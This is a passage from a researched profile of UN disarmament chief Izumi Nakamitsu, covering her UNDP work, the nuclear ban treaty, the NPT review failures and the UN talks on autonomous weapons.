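It does admit that the project started with too narrow a focus. UNDP began with private houses, then realised that schools, health posts and government offices were equally urgent because people could not get services without them. Other UNDP projects supplied replacement facilities, and the agency later planned to clear damaged public buildings in three districts. UNDP was still using the same approach years after Nakamitsu left. After an earthquake destroyed the district office in Jajarkot in November 2023, officials worked from tents for months until UNDP gave them a prefabricated building (UNDP, *Rebuilding futures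 after disaster*, 2026).

### Using development money to prevent wars

Nakamitsu wanted development agencies to act before a crisis as well. On natural disasters, she told IPS that nobody can prevent an earthquake, but spending on preparation reduces the damage and the cost of feeding people afterwards. UNDP had invested $2 billion in such preparation over ten years and helped many governments write disaster laws.

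By 2016 she was making a similar case about war. She told the Princeton newspaper that the UN had become better at diplomatic prevention, such as starting talks between opponents before they fought, but had done much less to direct development money towards the weaknesses in a country that might lead to conflict. She admitted that the benefit was hard to prove, and said she didn't "even know if there is methodology to prove" it. A country that receives aid and stays peaceful might have stayed peaceful anyway.

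She mentioned that the UN and the World Bank were starting a study, almost certainly the one they published in 2018 as *Pathways for Peace*. It found that many conflicts grow out of groups' exclusion from power, land, services and justice, which supports her case for looking beyond diplomacy. It also estimated that better prevention would save between $5 billion and $70 billion a year, depending on assumptions about the damage wars do, the cost of prevention and how often prevention works. Nakamitsu said nobody knew how to measure how often it works, so the study strengthened the economic argument without removing her doubt. Governments had not done much to test that argument. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged in its 2017 yearbook that prevention was still "mostly aspirational".

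As an example of quiet prevention, she said the UN was working behind the scenes on Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority without citizenship, because public pressure might provoke a backlash. She hoped the country's new government would find a more lasting solution. Less than a year later, a military campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Gert Rosenthal, a former Guatemalan foreign minister, concluded in a 2019 inquiry for the UN that there had been a systemic failure by the organisation in Myanmar, partly because its officials never agreed on how to combine quiet diplomacy with public criticism. Nakamitsu was not in charge of that policy, but she had defended its use of quiet diplomacy.

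### The refugee and migrant summit

On 1 November 2016 Ban gave Nakamitsu a second job, as interim Special Adviser on the follow-up to that September's summit on refugees and migrants. War and persecution had displaced 65.3 million people by the end of 2015, according to UN News Centre's *UN senior advisor discusses blueprint to strengthen global responses*. Of these, 21.3 million were refugees and 40.8 million were still inside their own countries. Two weeks before her appointment, Nakamitsu had told the Princeton newspaper that people displaced within their own countries got too little attention. The summit, however, was mainly about people who had crossed a border.

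All 193 UN members adopted the New York Declaration at the summit. They promised to save lives, to share responsibility for refugees more fairly, and to help new arrivals learn the language, find work and get an education. These commitments were political, and no court could enforce them. The declaration was also weaker than UN officials had wanted. Karen AbuZayd, the American who preceded Nakamitsu as adviser, gave two examples in UN News Centre's *New global compact "should make difference" in lives of refugees and migrants* (2016). Her side had asked that refugee children start school within days and never be detained. Governments agreed to get them into school within a few months and to detain them "seldom if ever".

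The declaration left the details to two further agreements, or "global compacts", due in 2018. UNHCR would draft the refugee compact in consultation with governments, while governments would negotiate the migration compact themselves, with two countries leading the talks. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, the International Organization for Migration joined the UN system at the summit.

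A central part of Nakamitsu's new job was getting the UN's agencies to work together on the declaration. She also had to help governments keep their promises. But the appointment was part-time and for only three months, on top of her work at UNDP, according to the United Nations' *UN chief appoints Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan as special adviser* (2016). She was keeping the process going while Guterres prepared to replace Ban in January, and neither her biographies nor the announcement credits her with a particular result. In March 2017 Guterres appointed Louise Arbour, a Canadian former UN human rights chief, to lead the follow-up on migration.

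Nakamitsu left UNDP for the disarmament post that spring, and Bruno Lemarquis ran the Crisis Response Unit as acting head for about a year. Guterres named Asako Okai as her permanent successor on 6 June 2018, according to the United Nations' *Ms. Asako Okai of Japan* (2018).

The General Assembly endorsed both compacts in December 2018. The refugee compact passed by 181 votes to 2, with the United States and Hungary against. The migration compact was more divisive, although it too was non-binding and left border policy to each country. The United States had pulled out of the talks a year earlier, and several European governments turned against the text before the vote. It passed by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions.

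## Why was she chosen to lead disarmament, and what has she done in the post?

Nakamitsu had never asked for the disarmament post or imagined herself in it. António Guterres offered it to her in 2017, soon after he became Secretary-General, and she told *Gaikō* that spring that her first reaction was "What?" She asked him whether it mattered that she knew nothing about disarmament. He replied that she did not need to be an expert, because there were already experts in each field, and that he wanted political judgement and negotiating skill at the top.

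In her own humorous account of the conversation, he also said twice that he wanted an unconventional person who would shake up the organisation. She asked if he saw her that way, and he seemed surprised that she didn't see herself that way. She later told Yawataya, more seriously, that she accepted because her work in relief, peacekeeping and development had taught her how closely weapons were tied to the wars she dealt with.

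As Secretary-General, Guterres could fill the post without following the recruitment rules for other staff, according to Blue Smoke's *The UN's Senior Management Group*, a blog page that tracks top UN appointments. The blog calls for a more open process, and Nakamitsu's appointment is a fair example of why, since she had not sought the job and said she knew nothing about disarmament.

### A generalist in a specialist's job

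Most of her recent predecessors were diplomats, and several already knew the disarmament field. Two had presided over review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, while the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promise to pursue disarmament. The dates below come from Nastranis.

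| Head of UN disarmament | Dates | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jayantha Dhanapala, Sri Lanka | 1998–2003 | Diplomat; presided over the 1995 NPT conference, which extended the treaty indefinitely |
| Nobuyasu Abe, Japan | 2003–2006 | Diplomat; had run arms control at Japan's foreign ministry |
| Nobuaki Tanaka, Japan | 2006–2007 | Diplomat |
| Sergio Duarte, Brazil | 2007–2012 | Diplomat; presided over the 2005 NPT conference, which failed |
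| Angela Kane, Germany | 2012–2015 | UN career official; had run the UN's management department |
| Kim Won-soo, South Korea | 2015–2017 | Diplomat; senior aide to Ban Ki-moon |

Nakamitsu is the second woman to hold the job, after Kane. Asked what that meant, she said in UN News' *"Disarmament matters in times of crisis," stresses new High Representative* that she had never thought about it and that the most qualified person should have the job.

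There is a good case for giving the job to a specialist. Disarmament treaties depend on definitions and inspection rules that negotiators have argued over for decades, and a newcomer has to rely on her staff to spot what a change of wording concedes. Nakamitsu was open about being new to the subject, telling UN News that she aimed to understand it, including its technical details, in her first 100 days. The talks on a nuclear ban treaty finished well before that period ended.

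But the High Representative does not write treaties or run inspections, and governments already have plenty of technical advice. The Conference on Disarmament had been deadlocked since 1996, under specialists and generalists alike. Nakamitsu also had some relevant experience. In *Women in disarmament*, Nakamitsu (2020) recalled going to Sarajevo in the summer of 1992 to head UNHCR's office inside the peacekeepers' headquarters, where she had to win over officers who dismissed her humanitarian arguments as "soft female" views. Guterres's reasoning is convincing for a post that consists largely of persuasion, though it would be much less convincing for the head of a weapons inspectorate.

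### What she wanted to do

In 2017 she mainly argued that disarmament is about more than nuclear weapons. Conventional arms, especially small arms, kill most victims, and she thought her office could have the most visible effect there, for example by helping governments store ammunition safely so that it does not explode or go missing. In *Gaikō* she also listed cyberattacks, AI, the peaceful use of space, unmanned weapons and robotics as newer subjects. UN members agreed that they needed to discuss these together, but had barely started. She wanted a structure that could deal with old and new weapons as a whole.

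Nakamitsu hoped to steer AI towards peaceful uses while regulating it, and she suspected that people in private companies understood it better than governments did. She called this a very intellectual challenge and admitted that nothing had been achieved yet.

Nakamitsu also had to answer the argument, often made by governments, that they can't give up weapons while their rivals are arming. She replied that tension makes disarmament more necessary, because talks can build trust and keep a crisis from becoming a catastrophe. In a Nagasaki University dialogue with the disarmament scholar Fumihiko Yoshida in June 2020, she called disarmament a tool of security and said people had probably understood this during the Cold War.

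The Cold War partly supports her argument, since Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals while they were enemies, but they did so because both governments saw an advantage in it. Her argument is a reason for rivals to talk, but not for a government to disarm if it thinks the other side will cheat or keep building weapons.

### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Governments adopted it by 122 votes to one on 7 July 2017, about two months after Nakamitsu took office. The Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

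Yawataya gives Nakamitsu far too much credit in writing that she achieved this, as does a photo caption in the same profile that credits her tenacious negotiating with bringing 122 countries on board. In December 2016, before Guterres took office, 113 countries had voted in the General Assembly to hold the talks. The first session opened two days before he announced her appointment. Elayne Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva, presided over the negotiations, and the governments taking part settled the text. Yoshida (2018), in *UN on Nuclear Disarmament and the Ban Treaty*, more accurately writes that Nakamitsu "provided support to the negotiation process".

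That support included advice on who could join the treaty. She told UN News during the talks that the Secretariat was urging negotiators to keep it open to the nuclear-armed countries, none of which was taking part. The finished treaty lets such a country join if it agrees to destroy its weapons by a deadline. Negotiators had their own proposals on this point, so it is hard to tell how much her office's advice influenced the outcome.

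Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, protested against the treaty outside the hall on the first day of negotiations, joined by Britain, France and several eastern European allies. Japan's ambassador, Nobushige Takamizawa, said that a treaty without the nuclear powers would only deepen the division between countries, according to Nastranis.

Nakamitsu gave a conciliatory reply in *Gaikō*, saying that there were several routes to nuclear disarmament, that staying out of the ban treaty did not make a country an opponent of disarmament, and that the NPT was still the cornerstone. She thought the ban treaty had helped the NPT by adding to a feeling that the next NPT review had to succeed. The ban treaty took effect in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. The critics were right that it would not reduce arsenals by itself, but many of its supporters had the longer-term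 aim of making nuclear weapons as unacceptable as chemical ones.

### The Agenda for Disarmament

Nakamitsu had a much larger role in the Agenda for Disarmament, which Guterres launched in Geneva in May 2018. Yawataya says Nakamitsu's office consulted about 80 countries on it. The agenda was the Secretary-General's own programme, so governments did not have to vote on it and it does not bind them.

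Nakamitsu described its four parts:

- "Disarmament to save humanity" is about eliminating nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.
- "Disarmament that saves lives" is about limiting conventional weapons and the harm they do to civilians.
- "Disarmament for future generations" is about keeping new military technology under control.
- The last part is about partnerships with people outside the usual circle of diplomats, including women's groups, young people and companies.

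The Agenda put into practice her idea of treating all weapons together. It also included work that her office could do without waiting for the big powers. One project used European Union money to help governments and campaigners consider women's needs in work on small arms. Another, called Youth4Disarmament, trained young people and chose ten "Youth Champions". Nakamitsu promised not to sit on single-sex panels. In 2020 women still gave only one in four statements in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

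Yawataya considered the Agenda and the ban treaty together a splendid "shake-up" that had brought a stagnant subject up to date. The Agenda changed what the UN talked about, but the governments with the most weapons mostly moved away from disarmament. The United States and Russia let their treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapse in 2019, and their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in early 2026.

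### Chemical weapons in Syria

Nakamitsu took office less than a month after a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and promised to give up its stockpile. She told UN News that the taboo against chemical weapons was weakening and that those who used them had to be held accountable.

Nakamitsu briefed the Security Council, which had asked in 2013 for monthly reports on the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons stockpile. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out the inspections. Year after year, she told the Council that Syria's declaration of what it had possessed contained gaps and contradictions, so the OPCW could not accept it as accurate and complete.

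Russia and Syria accused the inspectors of political bias. Nakamitsu defended the OPCW's impartiality and professionalism and kept asking Syria to explain the gaps, but she could do little more. In October 2017 a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and Russia then used its veto to stop the Security Council from extending the investigators' mandate.

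Her briefings kept Syria's chemical weapons on the Security Council's agenda and put the unanswered questions on record, but they did not persuade Bashar al-Assad's government to answer them. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors search for any remaining weapons.

### The NPT and the weakening nuclear order

Nakamitsu was fairly optimistic about the NPT at first. Countries review the treaty roughly every five years, and since 2000 successful and failed conferences had alternated. The 2015 conference had failed, so she told *Gaikō* that the next one should succeed if the pattern held.

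The pandemic delayed that conference from 2020 to 2022. In the Nagasaki University dialogue, she said experts from countries without nuclear weapons increasingly feared that the principle of never using them was eroding. She wanted governments to reaffirm Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. She also hoped that the cost of the pandemic would hold down military budgets and create a brief opportunity for arms control.

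She got the statement in January 2022, when the NPT's five nuclear powers endorsed it. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and in August it blocked the conference's final document over a passage about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Military spending rose throughout the pandemic.

By 2026 she was much more worried. At a press conference in Tokyo in April, she said another failure could begin a "hollowing-out" of the NPT, with people coming to see it as mere words on paper, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Official Concerned over Possible Hollowing-Out of NPT* (2026). Later that month she urged governments to make concessions. In Jiji Press' *U.N. Official Calls for Concessions at NPT Review Meeting* (2026), she said more people in Europe and elsewhere now believed they needed nuclear weapons for their security, and that the risk of their use might grow if the conference failed.

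She had also noticed growing cynicism among non-aligned countries, which have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons and see the nuclear powers expanding or modernising their arsenals. In an interview with the Japan Institute of International Affairs, she called it "very dangerous" that people were questioning the nuclear order, according to UNODA's summary, *"At a Time of Nuclear Uncertainty", an interview with Izumi Nakamitsu*. She attributed the strain on that order to rivalry between governments, arms races and new technology.

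The conference opened in New York on 27 April and failed on 22 May. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, went through four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a paragraph saying that Iran had broken its obligations and could never acquire nuclear weapons. Viet then sought only a procedural agreement to strengthen future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

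The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) agrees about Iran but puts more of the blame on Washington, which insisted on the references. It also criticises the "intransigence" of all five nuclear powers. Even a successful conference would have adopted only a modest document that largely repeated old promises.

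Nakamitsu was unusually blunt after the nuclear treaty review ended without consensus. She told the nuclear powers it was "simply wrong" to assume that other countries would keep their side of the treaty if the nuclear powers did not disarm (Lennon, 2026, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*). The review was the third in a row to fail, and the next is not due until 2031.

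Her rebuke described the bargain fairly, but it does not fully explain what went wrong in New York, where the immediate dispute was over one country's alleged breach of the other half of the bargain. It would be unfair to blame the two failures during her time in office on Guterres's decision to appoint a generalist, because a specialist would have had no more power to settle the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

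### AI and autonomous weapons

The UN's longest-running debate about military AI is over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Nakamitsu told UN News in 2025 that giving a machine full power to decide to take a human life was morally repugnant and that international law should ban it. She presented this as the UN's position, which follows Guterres's 2023 call for a binding treaty by 2026.

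Nakamitsu thinks it is wrong to delegate the decision to a machine at all, so her objection would stand even if machines eventually made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, as some supporters of these weapons argue they could. That argument is more relevant to her practical worries. She told Yawataya that nobody could fully predict what would happen when governments turned new technology into weapons, and that her office had to consider how to protect civilians despite this.

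UNODA's *High Representative statements* also lists a video message she sent on 2 March 2026 to the government experts working on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In August, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their joint call for rules and warned that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

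The experts finished three years of work on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called their final report "significantly watered down", but said a record number of countries now supported negotiating binding rules.

On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

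Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, was more pessimistic about the same decision, writing that the talks ended without a mandate for a treaty because Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that 128 countries will simply keep talking until 2028. Guterres and Nakamitsu wanted a binding ban by the end of 2026 and will not get one, although having to produce a text is a step forward from general discussion. The forum works by consensus, so Russia or the United States could also block a binding text in 2028.

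### Will she stay after Guterres leaves?

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, but Nakamitsu's appointment does not have to end with it. By early December the UN had not named her successor. The UN does not normally publish the length of such contracts or announce their renewal. The blog Blue Smoke makes an informed guess that she had a five-year contract from May 2017, that Guterres renewed it in 2022, and that it runs until 1 May 2027. The blog warns that some of its information is inference.

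The last handover also suggests that she will still be in the post in January. Kim stayed on after Ban left at the end of 2016, and Nakamitsu replaced him four months later. This changeover could take longer because the Security Council has not agreed on a new Secretary-General. Its tenth straw poll, on 30 November, again produced no winner, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

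She is less likely to stay for long after that. Al Majalla's *Deadlock in UN succession battle could leave a vacuum* reports that officials of her rank have no right to expect renewal, and that diplomats predict high turnover among Guterres's appointees. She has already served more than nine years, much longer than any of the six people before her. In 2011 the UN's inspectors recommended renewing Under-Secretaries-General only once, although the Secretary-General does not have to follow that advice.

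The post could also change. In May 2026 Guterres said the UN would abolish some senior positions over the next two years, according to The Financial Express' *UN chief eyes leadership cuts as part of reform push*. Because the General Assembly backed the post's creation, a new Secretary-General would probably want governments' support before abolishing it or merging it with another.
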